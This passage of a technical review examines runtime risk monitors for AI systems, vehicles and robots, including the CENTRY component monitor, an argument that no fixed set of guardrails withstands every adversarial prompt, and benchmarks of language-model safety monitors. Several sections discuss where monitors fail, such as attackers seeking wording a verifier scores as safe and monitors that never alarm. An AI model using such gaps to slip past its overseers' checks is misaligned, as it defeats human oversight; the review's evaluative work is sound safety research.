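Engineers can estimate how often doctors overrule a degraded tool, but they can rarely say how likely a particular email or news report is under each hidden state. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a language model to fill this gap. The language model reads the latest evidence and returns a probability q(s) for each hidden state s. A separate Bayes filter combines this with the predicted belief b(s):

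new belief in s ∝ q(s)^η × b(s)

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the language model gets. Suppose the filter predicts a 10% chance of a market crisis and the language model returns 80%. The new belief is 31% with η = 1, 18% with η = 0.5, and an unchanged 10% with η = 0.

The formula treats q as a measure of the new evidence alone. But a language model's estimate of the probability of a crisis may already reflect how rare crises are, in which case the filter counts that rarity twice. In a companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the language model itself approximates the update. The paper separates errors in the updating from errors in the list of states, the forecasts, the policy, the utilities and the parameters, so that validators can check each on its own.

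Dixon turns the belief into a risk score by multiplying three quantities:

score = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × average loss on the worst 5% of days

Uncertainty is 0 when the filter is sure of the state and 1 when all states are equally likely. Dixon tried the method on daily share prices from 2021 to 2025, with four market states from "risk-on" to "crisis". The score was highest from March to June 2025, during the shock over US tariffs and the escalation between Israel and Iran. This result is plausible but weak evidence of predictive validity, because the "true" market states came from a rule of thumb based on price movements and the results include no calibration score. The language model may also have learned about the events of 2025 in training.

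A more basic problem is that multiplying by the uncertainty makes the score zero whenever the filter is completely certain, however large the possible loss. Yet Dixon points out that an agent can be confident, wrong and very risky.

### Risk from data, hardware and model

Dixon's hidden states describe the market in which the agent operates. *CENTRY*, a model that Bonny Banerjee and Geetha Raju published in November 2026, instead describes the AI system's own components. It splits the expected harm into three parts:

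R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Data includes training data and the documents a system retrieves. Hardware means computing resources such as memory, which are included on the view that more computing power allows more complex behaviour. Each part has a risk budget, the largest amount of risk it may contribute. Suppose the data have a budget of 0.3 days of healthy life lost per scan and an estimated risk of 0.4, while the other two parts have budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and estimated risks of 0.05 and 0.1. The total risk of 0.55 is within the overall budget of 0.6, but the data exceed their own budget, so the operator should act on the data.

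Banerjee and Raju offer the split as a tool for diagnosis and budgeting, and do not claim that the three parts act independently. The split has no term for the circumstances of use, so it does not cover the new scanner in the X-ray example, new users or new kinds of attack. They allow for extra terms but do not develop them.

The monitor estimates four hidden states using only the system's inputs and outputs. A fast state describes the current interaction, such as a conversation that has turned to a difficult subject, and three slow states describe the risk from data, hardware and model. The difference in speed is supposed to distinguish a problem in one conversation from a problem with the system. A disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 1.4 steps if the state keeps half of it from one step to the next, and in about 100 steps if the state keeps 99%. The operator would have to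 measure whether a real system's risks change this slowly.

At every step the monitor goes through a cycle of surprise, explanation, learning and prediction. It starts with a prediction of the next interaction, made in the previous round. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. To explain the interaction, a neural network updates the beliefs about the four states and condenses each slow state into a rating between 0 and 1. If a rating exceeds its threshold, the monitor intervenes in that component, for example by cutting off a document source, limiting computing power or switching to a safer model. The learning step then adjusts the monitor's own parameters to maximise

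E[ln p(y | z)] − β × KL(new belief ‖ predicted belief)

where y is the interaction and z the hidden states. The expectation is high when the beliefs make the observed behaviour likely. KL measures how far the new belief departs from the predicted one, and β sets the penalty for this. Finally, the monitor predicts the next interaction.

A harmful reply can be routine and an unexpected one harmless, so the monitor computes its risk ratings at every step, whether or not the interaction was surprising. The learning objective alone does little to make one slow state track the data and another track the model, so Banerjee and Raju rely on a training database of past cases whose causes are known from experiments, audits or incident investigations.

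One example of the method involves an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about combining two drugs, it replies that no special review is needed and cites no source. The monitor had given this type of reply a probability of 4%, so the surprise is 3.2, above the alert level of 2.5. The monitor's belief about the data state has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The data rating is the probability that this state exceeds zero. It is 97.7%, above the 30% threshold, while the hardware and model ratings are 1.1% and 3.6%. The monitor disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer confidently. The predicted data rating then falls to 2%.

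The example tests only whether the equations fit together. Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities, the beliefs and the effect of the intervention themselves, and they did not carry out the learning step. The example does not show whether a trained network would attribute such a reply to the data, whether the reply was wrong, or whether the intervention would prevent any harm. It also includes no forecast for the assistant without the intervention. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not yet validated the method experimentally.

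### The guarantees and their conditions

*CENTRY* contains 28 theorems, each with its own conditions. These are the most important for an operator:

| Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| All three risks stay within budget over a fixed period, with a chosen probability | The monitor's estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget are accurate to within a known margin, and some available intervention keeps them low enough |
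| In the long run, ratings exceed their thresholds only slightly on average | Each step removes a fixed share of the excess on average, apart from a limited disturbance |
| The learned policy does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight | The losses are convex and their gradients bounded, which need not hold for neural networks |
| Ratings converge to the true risks | The beliefs converge to the true hidden states, and the ratings correctly allow for any remaining uncertainty |
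| The expected delay in detecting a lasting shift has a known limit | The system is linear with Gaussian noise, the shift is large enough, and the filter uses the correct new parameter from the moment of the shift |
| The monitor attributes a fault to the right component with high probability | Only one component is at fault, and each leaves its own separate trace in behaviour |

Suppose the budget guarantee covers ten steps and permits a 5% probability of failure. With three components, there are 30 opportunities to exceed a budget, so splitting the 5% evenly allows each a probability of about 0.17%. Confirming such a low rate by counting would take about 1,800 cases with no excess. But nobody can directly observe whether the data's share of the risk exceeded its budget, so the calibration that the guarantee depends on is very hard to check.

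The limit on detection delay applies only if the filter already has the new parameter when the shift occurs. In practice, a monitor has to discover the shift. The betting tests in the previous section start without that information.

Another theorem limits the false alarm rate, but only per step. With a threshold three standard deviations above the normal level, the limit is 0.56% of steps, so a chatbot that sends 10,000 replies a day could produce up to 56 false alarms a day. An anytime-valid test can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

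### Two causes with the same symptoms

Suppose the medicines assistant normally gives overconfident answers 4% of the time. Either a bad document source or a flawed update to the model would raise this to 20%. Before looking at the data, the operator assigns a probability of 90% to no fault, 7% to a bad source and 3% to a flawed update. Ten of the next 50 answers are overconfident. This result is about 6,600 times as likely with either fault as with none, so the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 99.9%.

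The two faults, however, predict the data equally well, and the ratio between them does not change:

P(source | data) / P(update | data) = (0.07 / 0.03) × 1 = 70 / 30

If there is a fault, the probability that the source caused it is still 70%, and it will be 70% after 50,000 answers. The data have shown that something is wrong, but the 70% is the operator's initial guess, and someone reading it on a dashboard could easily mistake it for a conclusion drawn from the data.

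Banerjee and Raju grant that behaviour alone need not identify the component at fault. Their theorem on attribution requires each component to affect behaviour in a distinguishable way. With completely separate traces and independent observations, the number of observations that suffices to tell two candidate causes apart is

N = 8 / (I × Δ²) × ln(7/δ)

where Δ is the size of the shift, I the information about it in each observation, and δ the permitted chance of error. If the shift is as large as the noise (I × Δ² = 1), 40 observations are enough for 95% confidence. If it is a tenth as large, the number is about 4,000. The formula does not cover the assistant's two faults, which leave the same trace, and no amount of data of this kind would separate them.

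Another theorem in *CENTRY* shows that the influence of the initial belief can fade, but this does not necessarily mean that the operator has learned more about the cause. It fades if the model of how hidden states change draws different beliefs together and new observations do not push them apart. Suppose the operator assumes that each week the fault has a 10% probability of moving from one component to the other. The 70% then becomes 66% after a week and about 52% after ten, even though the data still favour neither cause. An operator who made the same assumption but started at 30% would also approach 50%, so the two would end up agreeing only because of that assumption.

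The operator can test which cause is to blame by switching off the suspect source and leaving the model alone. The rate of overconfident answers should then return to 4% if the source was at fault and stay at 20% if the update was. If none of the next 20 answers is overconfident, the probability that the source was to blame rises from 70% to 99%. Banerjee and Raju include such controlled changes among the evidence for their training database, but their rule for choosing interventions weighs expected surprise, risk and cost, and doesn't explicitly count what an intervention would reveal. An operator in a hurry might switch off the source and reverse the update at the same time. This could well stop the overconfident answers, but the probability that the source was to blame would still be 70%.

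### A limit on fixed safeguards

These models depend on behaviour following patterns that a monitor can learn, and an attacker can deliberately depart from those patterns. Vassilev (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May–June) that no finite, fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

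The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev's preprint of December 2025 uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which concerns the length of computer programs. A long text without any pattern has no short description, so any program that prints it must also be long. Suppose a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm that no program shorter than a billion bits can print a certain forbidden prompt. A short program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed such a case, and print that prompt. This would be a contradiction, because the search program is itself shorter than a billion bits. The checker can therefore never confirm such a statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

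Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed policy. This step is questionable because the statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that prints it. For example, a fixed, finite filter that blocks everything lets no harmful prompt through, though it is useless. The conclusion also requires the premise that no finite set of rules can stop every harmful prompt and still let legitimate requests through. Vassilev's discussion of the ambiguity of human language makes this premise plausible, but the formal proof does not establish it.

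Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of prompts is then finite, so a complete list of harmful ones could exist in principle, but nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt.

The proof seems to have attracted little published criticism so far. A related theorem, in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), bears more directly on safety. It concerns a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The programs must never perform a certain forbidden action. One program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. More generally,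 a method that could certify every safe program, and no unsafe one, would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no period of good behaviour proves that it will never commit one.

A gatekeeper can still refuse every program that it cannot certify, but it will then refuse some safe ones. With a time limit, every rule can be checked, though checking some programs takes about as long as running them for the whole period.

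These results count against a permanent certificate for a useful system that must handle any input, but they do not show how often safeguards fail. A filter is imperfect in Vassilev's sense whether it fails on one prompt in a trillion or on every second prompt. Pérez-Acle states that the theorems give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle arose in adversarial cases rather than typical ones.

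Vassilev counts drift detection, anomaly detection and audit trails among the guardrails, so the limit applies to a monitor with fixed rules as much as to a filter. An updated monitor is still a finite set of rules, so it has its own gaps.

In its June 2026 announcement, NIST recommends three measures: constant red-teaming to find harmful prompts before attackers do; continuous updates to block those prompts; and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The proof supports the case against relying on a single assessment, but it does not show that continuous monitoring and updating will work. Their success depends on whether defenders can find and close gaps faster and more cheaply than attackers can exploit them, and we can only learn that from evidence on real systems.

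## Simulation tests of dynamic risk scores for vehicles

In a simulator, researchers can crash a car hundreds of times in a day and compare the crashes with the risk the car's software estimated. That many collisions rarely happen on real roads. Hartsell and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021 on ReSonAte, their bow-tie method. Researchers have since tested risk scores on recorded driving and tested failure alarms on physical robots.

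### From threats to a collision rate

ReSonAte's bow-tie diagram for a car covers one hazard, an obstruction in the road. The two threats are a pedestrian crossing and another vehicle in the car's path. The barrier against both is a neural network that steers the car and sets its speed from camera images. If the network fails, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the top event in the middle of the diagram. The recovery barrier is a radar-based automatic emergency brake, and if that also fails, the consequence is a collision.

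The calculation follows the diagram from left to right:

top-event rate = sum over threats of (threat rate × probability that its barrier fails)

collision rate = top-event rate × probability that the emergency brakes fail

If collisions occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one within time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose that pedestrians and vehicles each get in the way once a minute, the network handles 90% of them, and the emergency brakes work 80% of the time. The top-event rate is 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 a minute, and the collision rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute. The chance of a collision within ten minutes is 33%. If mud then blocks a camera and the network's success rate drops to 60%, the collision rate rises to (0.4 + 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.16 a minute, and the chance of a collision within ten minutes rises to 80%.

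Somebody has to supply the 60%. Hartsell and colleagues simulated 300 scenes in which another vehicle always got in the way, while the weather and the camera faults varied. If n of the scenes had a certain fault and the network failed in k of those, they estimated its success rate under that fault as

1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With 15 failures in 38 scenes, this gives 60%. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few scenes.

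The network's success depended on seven monitor readings. Six were yes-or-no detectors for blur and blockage on the three cameras, and the seventh measured how unfamiliar the images looked. The six detectors alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes would provide an average of fewer than five per combination. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately and combined the results by multiplication. If the network succeeds in 80% of all scenes, 60% of those with a blocked camera and 60% of those with a blurred one, the estimate for scenes with both faults is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 45%. This is correct only if the faults occur independently of each other, both in general and among the scenes where the network succeeds. Otherwise, the formula can give impossible results. With the same overall success rate of 80%, two favourable conditions with success rates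 of 95% each would combine to 113%.

### Estimated and observed collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the risk score in CARLA, an open simulator of city driving. They generated 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and added glare, blur and blocked cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute over 608 one-minute runs. The estimated collision rate roughly matched the observed rate for estimates up to about one collision a minute. Higher estimates exceeded the observed rate.

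To measure how much the score helped, the researchers compared it with a fixed rate. If the estimated rate for a run is λ, the probability of k collisions in that minute is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The logarithms of these probabilities for the observed collision counts add up to −709.8 for the dynamic score and −740.7 for a fixed rate of 0.829, and a higher total is better. The fixed rate had an unfair advantage because it was calculated from the observed collisions, and no other fixed rate could have scored higher on these runs.

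The gap of 30.9 is a difference between log-likelihoods, although the paper calls it a likelihood ratio. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion to one. This figure overstates the evidence, because the 608 runs repeat only 46 scenes. On average, the dynamic score gave the actual outcome of a run about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did. The score was clearly informative, but not very informative about any single minute, and some of the remaining uncertainty is chance that no score could remove. The fixed rate also ignores the weather. A simple rule with one rate for dry roads and another for heavy rain might have achieved much of the same gain, but Hartsell and colleagues did not test one.

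The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it take much longer. Together they lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in the longer cycle, compared with 33 centimetres in the shorter one. The system therefore missed the usual deadlines of tens of milliseconds. The monitor for unfamiliar images was the most demanding, so a less demanding one might solve the problem.

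Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, then dropped to 15% after the software redistributed the work among the thrusters. They had not yet compared these estimates with actual collisions.

### What the simulator could hide

Hartsell and colleagues assumed that barriers fail independently, but this matters less for the brakes because they estimated the brakes' reliability only from situations in which the network had already failed. That estimate is still an average over the causes of failure in their tests. If most of those failures came from blocked cameras, which don't affect the radar, the brakes would look reliable, and the score would be too low for an obstacle that cameras and radar both miss.

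Using one simulator for fitting and validation is a bigger problem. A few of the 46 scenes served both purposes. If CARLA made radar unrealistically reliable in heavy rain, the estimated failure rate of the brakes and the number of simulated collisions would both be too low, so they would still agree. Agreement inside a simulator is good evidence that the arithmetic works and that the monitors detect the faults the researchers introduced, but it cannot reveal an error that the simulator shares with the score.

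Another limitation is the high crash rate. The car hit something every 72 seconds, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a refined production system would have accidents only in rare combinations of circumstances. If a car collided once in 100,000 hours, ten hours of simulation would almost certainly contain no collision, and the test could not distinguish a good score from a useless one. That rate is also about five million times lower than the one in the experiment, so good calibration in the experiment is little evidence of good calibration at the lower rate.

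The same research group later used the score to search for dangerous scenes. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared five search methods, each of which generated 250 CARLA scenes. The group's two new methods learned from earlier results, and 83% and 92% of their scenes were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for three standard methods. This comparison is partly circular because the definition of high risk relied on the score that the new methods were designed to raise. The method with the highest percentage was also so slow that random search found about twice as many high-risk scenes per hour.

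Actual violations were rare even where the scored risk was high. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the well-trained network and the effective emergency brakes. But these are the barriers in the bow-tie diagram, so the score should already include their reliability. The mismatch suggests that the score was too high, but does not prove it, because the violations they counted in the search were mostly of a different kind (running red lights and stop signs, or leaving the route).

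An exaggerated score can still be useful for choosing what to test. After retraining with 50 of the high-risk scenes, the network committed violations in 6 of 80 test scenes, compared with 11 before. With numbers this small, the improvement could be due to chance.

### A Bayesian network for valet parking

ReSonAte's bow-tie diagrams permit only straight chains of events, but in practice one condition can influence several events. Speed, for example, affects both whether a car detects a pedestrian and whether it can stop. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network, which can represent such influences. It studies automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car drives itself to a free space. The main danger is that the car's object detector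 misses a pedestrian.

The method begins with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Each event in the tree becomes a node in a Bayesian network, with a table giving its probability under every combination of its causes. Suppose dense fog alone makes the detector miss a pedestrian 30% of the time, and poor light alone 10%. If the two act independently, an OR gate gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% when both are present. A collision also requires a pedestrian in the car's path, so an AND gate combines the two conditions. If the chance of a pedestrian being there is 5%, the probability of a collision is about 1.9%. When the sensors detect that the fog has lifted, leaving only poor light, the network lowers this to 0.5%.

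Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a network that produces a confidence score for the detector, not a collision rate. The network combines the current conditions with the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the detector's own uncertainty. To measure this uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs vary.

The score depends heavily on numbers that people choose. Experts fill in the initial probability tables, which simulation or operating data can later refine. The measure of completeness is the number of relevant scenes in the training data divided by the total number of samples, so a thousand near-identical pictures of one foggy car park could score 100%. Automatic refinement can also produce contradictory rules. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to learn the limits within which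 the car can operate safely. One resulting rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the limits. Another, for the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside them, provided the rain is not too heavy. An engineer would have to notice and resolve this contradiction before a car used these rules.

In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's CARLA demonstration, a script changed the weather as the car drove, and the network updated its confidence. This shows that the calculation can run while a simulated car is driving. They did not compare the confidence values with missed pedestrians or collisions, so whether low confidence precedes danger remains untested.

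### Scores tested on recorded driving

Recordings of ordinary drivers contain few crashes, so traditional risk scores measure near misses instead. The best known is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of two seconds. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that such measures reliably rank encounters by severity but don't reliably estimate absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely.

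*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained without crash labels. The model learns how much space drivers normally leave in given circumstances and treats unusually small gaps as risky. On 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, a basic version gave a median of 2.6 seconds to prevent the collision. This is much stronger evidence than a simulated crash can provide. However, how unusual a gap is remains an imperfect measure of danger. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, the model may treat those gaps as normal.

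Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, raise this objection and train a score on comparisons instead. A moment shortly before a crash counts as riskier than an earlier moment in the same recording. Any moment in a dangerous recording counts as riskier than one in an uneventful recording, and any scene becomes riskier if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises. The model gives each moment a score R, and the probability that moment A is riskier than moment B is

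1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the comparisons. The data came from the 100-Car study, which recorded 100 cars for a year over about two million miles, and included 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones. Li and colleagues considered only alarm thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. Over that range, their score's false alarm rate averaged about 3% on sequences not used in training, compared with 16% to 20% for three traditional measures and Jiao and colleagues' model. On crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study not used in training, the new score's rate rose to 14%, compared with 24% for Jiao and colleagues' model and around 50% for the traditional measures.

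False alarm rates would probably be higher than these in everyday traffic, because Li and colleagues left out safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared. Such sequences might set off false alarms, for example when a driver brakes sharply for a ball and hits nothing. Danger is also far rarer on the road than in their data. If one sequence in 1,000 were dangerous, a monitor that caught 90% of the dangerous sequences and had a false alarm rate of 3% would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct one.

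In one experiment, they trained the score only on crashes and safe drives from a simulator called MetaDrive, then tested it on real recordings. The average false alarm rate was about 80%, compared with 95% for guessing. Adding simulated data to a small amount of real data cut the rate from 29% to about 17%, but with plenty of real data it made almost no difference. ReSonAte's probabilities also came from a simulator, so they may transfer poorly to real conditions too, though this experiment doesn't establish that. The cars in MetaDrive all used one simple formula to keep their distance, and data from a more realistic simulator might transfer better.

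Even a score that ranks danger perfectly is not a calibrated probability of a crash. Extreme value theory can estimate that probability by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to the point of contact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes 2025 work by Anis and colleagues that used this method to estimate crash risk from the sensor data of automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The extrapolation holds only if crashes follow the same pattern as near misses, and crashes in which a distracted driver never brakes may not. Comparing the estimates with actual crash counts would test this assumption.

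Some tests on recordings do not involve harm. The risk labels in *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) are thresholds on following distance and harsh manoeuvres, so a high accuracy would mean only that the model reproduces those thresholds. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) illustrates its score with selected encounters. In one of them, the risk peaks at the moment of collision, as almost any measure of closeness would.

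### Robots, alarms and the clock

Physical robots let researchers repeat a task until they have enough failures to study. These failures are usually botched tasks, such as a misplaced block, rather than injuries, so the results are better evidence about alarms than about the risk of harm. Some monitors also do not predict failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, only detects them as they occur.

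Researchers often set the alarm threshold from a few successful runs. For a surgical robot, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest score across 19 such runs as the threshold. If conditions stay the same, the next successful run has a one in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm, because each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The test on the physical robot includes 20 successful runs and ten failures of each type. Even if none of the 20 successful runs triggered an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

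*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that such guarantees do not strictly hold in use, because hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set each threshold so that about nine in ten calibration runs stayed below it, but in the real-world tests one detector, which reacts to unfamiliar camera images, flagged about 60% of the successful runs.

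*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the tests. A robot usually stops when it succeeds, whereas a failing robot carries on until time runs out. If a successful run ends after 16 steps and a failed one after 48, an alarm set to go off at step 24 will flag only the failed run, whatever the robot is doing. The researchers therefore compared an alarm based only on elapsed time with FIPER, a monitor that uses the robot's camera images and planned movements. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs left unflagged. Guessing would score 50%.

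The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%. Both caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of the successful runs. In another experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%.

Deducting points for late alarms reduces the problem, and on that measure the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. A stricter remedy is to compare only runs still going at a given moment, when a clock can do no better than chance. FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way through the time limit was 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. Li, Fan and colleagues also measured what camera images added to a monitor that already had the robot's position and movements. In 1,248 runs, the images raised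 the chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one by about a third of a percentage point, well short of the two points the team had set in advance as a worthwhile gain.

The driving tests may have a milder form of the same flaw. In the 100-Car data that Li, Zhong and colleagues used, each dangerous sequence began at least 4.5 seconds before impact, while a safe one had to last only two seconds. An alarm at any point in a sequence counted, so if the dangerous sequences were longer on average, they had more chances to trigger one. Scoring the same recordings by elapsed time alone would show how much of the risk score's advantage over guessing comes from sequence length.

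## Benchmark tests of monitors and risk scores for language models and agents

Monitors for language models are easier to test than monitors for cars or robots. Researchers store thousands of replies or planned actions, label each one safe or unsafe, and run any monitor over the collection, called a benchmark, to measure its detection and false alarm rates directly. But the labels usually record someone's judgement rather than actual harm, and the researchers decide how many unsafe cases to include.

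### One threshold on a verifier's score

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) studies a simple monitor that can interrupt a language model while it is still writing. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. A step may be a fragment of a word, a line of a calculation or a whole reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ. The operator can then stop the text, send it to a stronger verifier or ask a person to review it.

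To set λ, the operator needs a calibration set of finished texts with known labels. Suppose it contains 199 safe texts, and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. One low score is enough to raise the alarm, so only the lowest score in each text matters. The operator sorts the 199 lowest scores and sets λ to the tenth from the bottom, so nine of these texts would have set off the alarm. A new safe text brings the total to 200, and its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks among the bottom ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

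In general, if k of n safe texts fall below the threshold, the condition is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

and the operator picks the highest threshold that meets it. The added 1 in the numerator treats the new text as if it were a false alarm. Statisticians call this method conformal risk control.

The conformal rule accounts for repeated looks at a text by using the text's lowest score, so it needs texts that end, unlike a betting test. The surgical robot's alarm in the previous section is the case with k = 0 and n = 19, the smallest number of safe cases that permits a 5% target. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 safe cases.

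The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 199 safe texts, nearly half of the possible sets would give a true false alarm rate above 5%, and about one in 20 would give nearly 8% or more. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter rule, which keeps the true rate below the target with a chosen confidence. At 90% confidence, it would allow only four of the 199 texts to fall below the threshold. The average false alarm rate would then be 2.5%, and the monitor would detect fewer unsafe texts.

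Neither rule guarantees that the monitor detects anything. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to AI agents that help maintain industrial machines, notes that a weak predictor reduces detection power but does not push the expected false alarm rate above its limit. A verifier that produced random numbers would also satisfy the rule.

An operator who worries more about missed cases can set the threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms. With 199 unsafe calibration texts, the lowest threshold that misses at most nine of them keeps the average miss rate at or below 5%. The operator must then accept the resulting false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on missed cases.

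Both versions assume that new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. This assumption can fail when new users arrive or when an attacker looks for wording that the verifier scores as safe.

### The comparison with a betting test

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn a verifier's scores into a betting test. The gambler's wealth is a ratio:

M = P(scores so far | unsafe) / P(scores so far | safe)

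For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. Nobody knows the two probabilities, so the method trains a classifier for every step, which estimates the chance f that the text is safe given its scores up to that point. By Bayes' theorem,

M ≈ (1 − f) / f × π / (1 − π)

where π is the share of safe texts in the training data. Suppose π is 80%. If the classifier gives a text a 25% chance of being safe after three steps, M is 3 × 4 = 12, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the chance falls to 15% at the next step, M rises to about 23 and the alarm sounds.

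The guarantee is exact only for the true ratio, which the classifiers estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which takes the highest value of M from each run in a separate group of successful runs and uses these values to set the alarm level. Schirmer and colleagues also calibrate a threshold on the most extreme value in each sequence, but they use the raw score instead of a ratio that takes the whole history into account.

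Schirmer and colleagues compared the monitors using the same scores and calibration data for each. The first task was to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge individual steps of a calculation.

Both threshold rules and the second version of the e-valuator stayed within their false alarm limits. The first version exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. It also detected the most wrong solutions at low targets, but exceeding the false alarm limit gives a monitor an unfair advantage in detection. The stricter threshold rule and the second e-valuator detected about the same number of wrong solutions. The threshold rules raised the alarm after about half of the solution, much sooner than the e-valuators.

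The difference in speed is less clear than it looks. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong solutions that a monitor detects, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late looks slower than one that misses them. They also measure the delay from the start of the solution rather than from the first wrong step, so an alarm at the halfway point could come long after the mistake or before it. If wrong solutions are longer than correct ones, the results may also share the flaw that Li, Fan and colleagues found in tests of robots.

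Schirmer and colleagues tested the detection of harmful text on two collections. One contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave and then rated their own success. The verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and the detection rate stayed below 80% even at high false alarm targets. The other collection, FineHarm, contains single replies. Its verifier was trained on similar replies to score them word by word, and the detection rate was close to 100%. The e-valuator's second version detected the most in the conversations, while the thresholds detected the most in FineHarm. The choice of verifier made a larger difference than the choice of statistical method.

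A verifier adds computation because a second model has to process the text at every step. Schirmer and colleagues tested a substitute on Mistral's mathematics solutions that needs no second model. It uses the probability Mistral gave to the least likely word in each step. At a false alarm target of about 30%, the detection rate fell from above 0.9 with the verifier to about 0.5. Flagging 30% of all solutions at random would give a detection rate of 0.3, so the substitute kept at most a third of the verifier's advantage over guessing. The loss may occur because a model can write a wrong step in highly predictable words.

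### Guarantees that a silent monitor can meet

Calibration sometimes produces a monitor that has no false alarms only because it never raises an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents monitors that give warnings for agents, language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. One test set a false alarm limit of 10% and included 48 runs with different settings, benchmarks and random seeds. In 25 of them, the monitor raised no alarm on any test task, including all 12 runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

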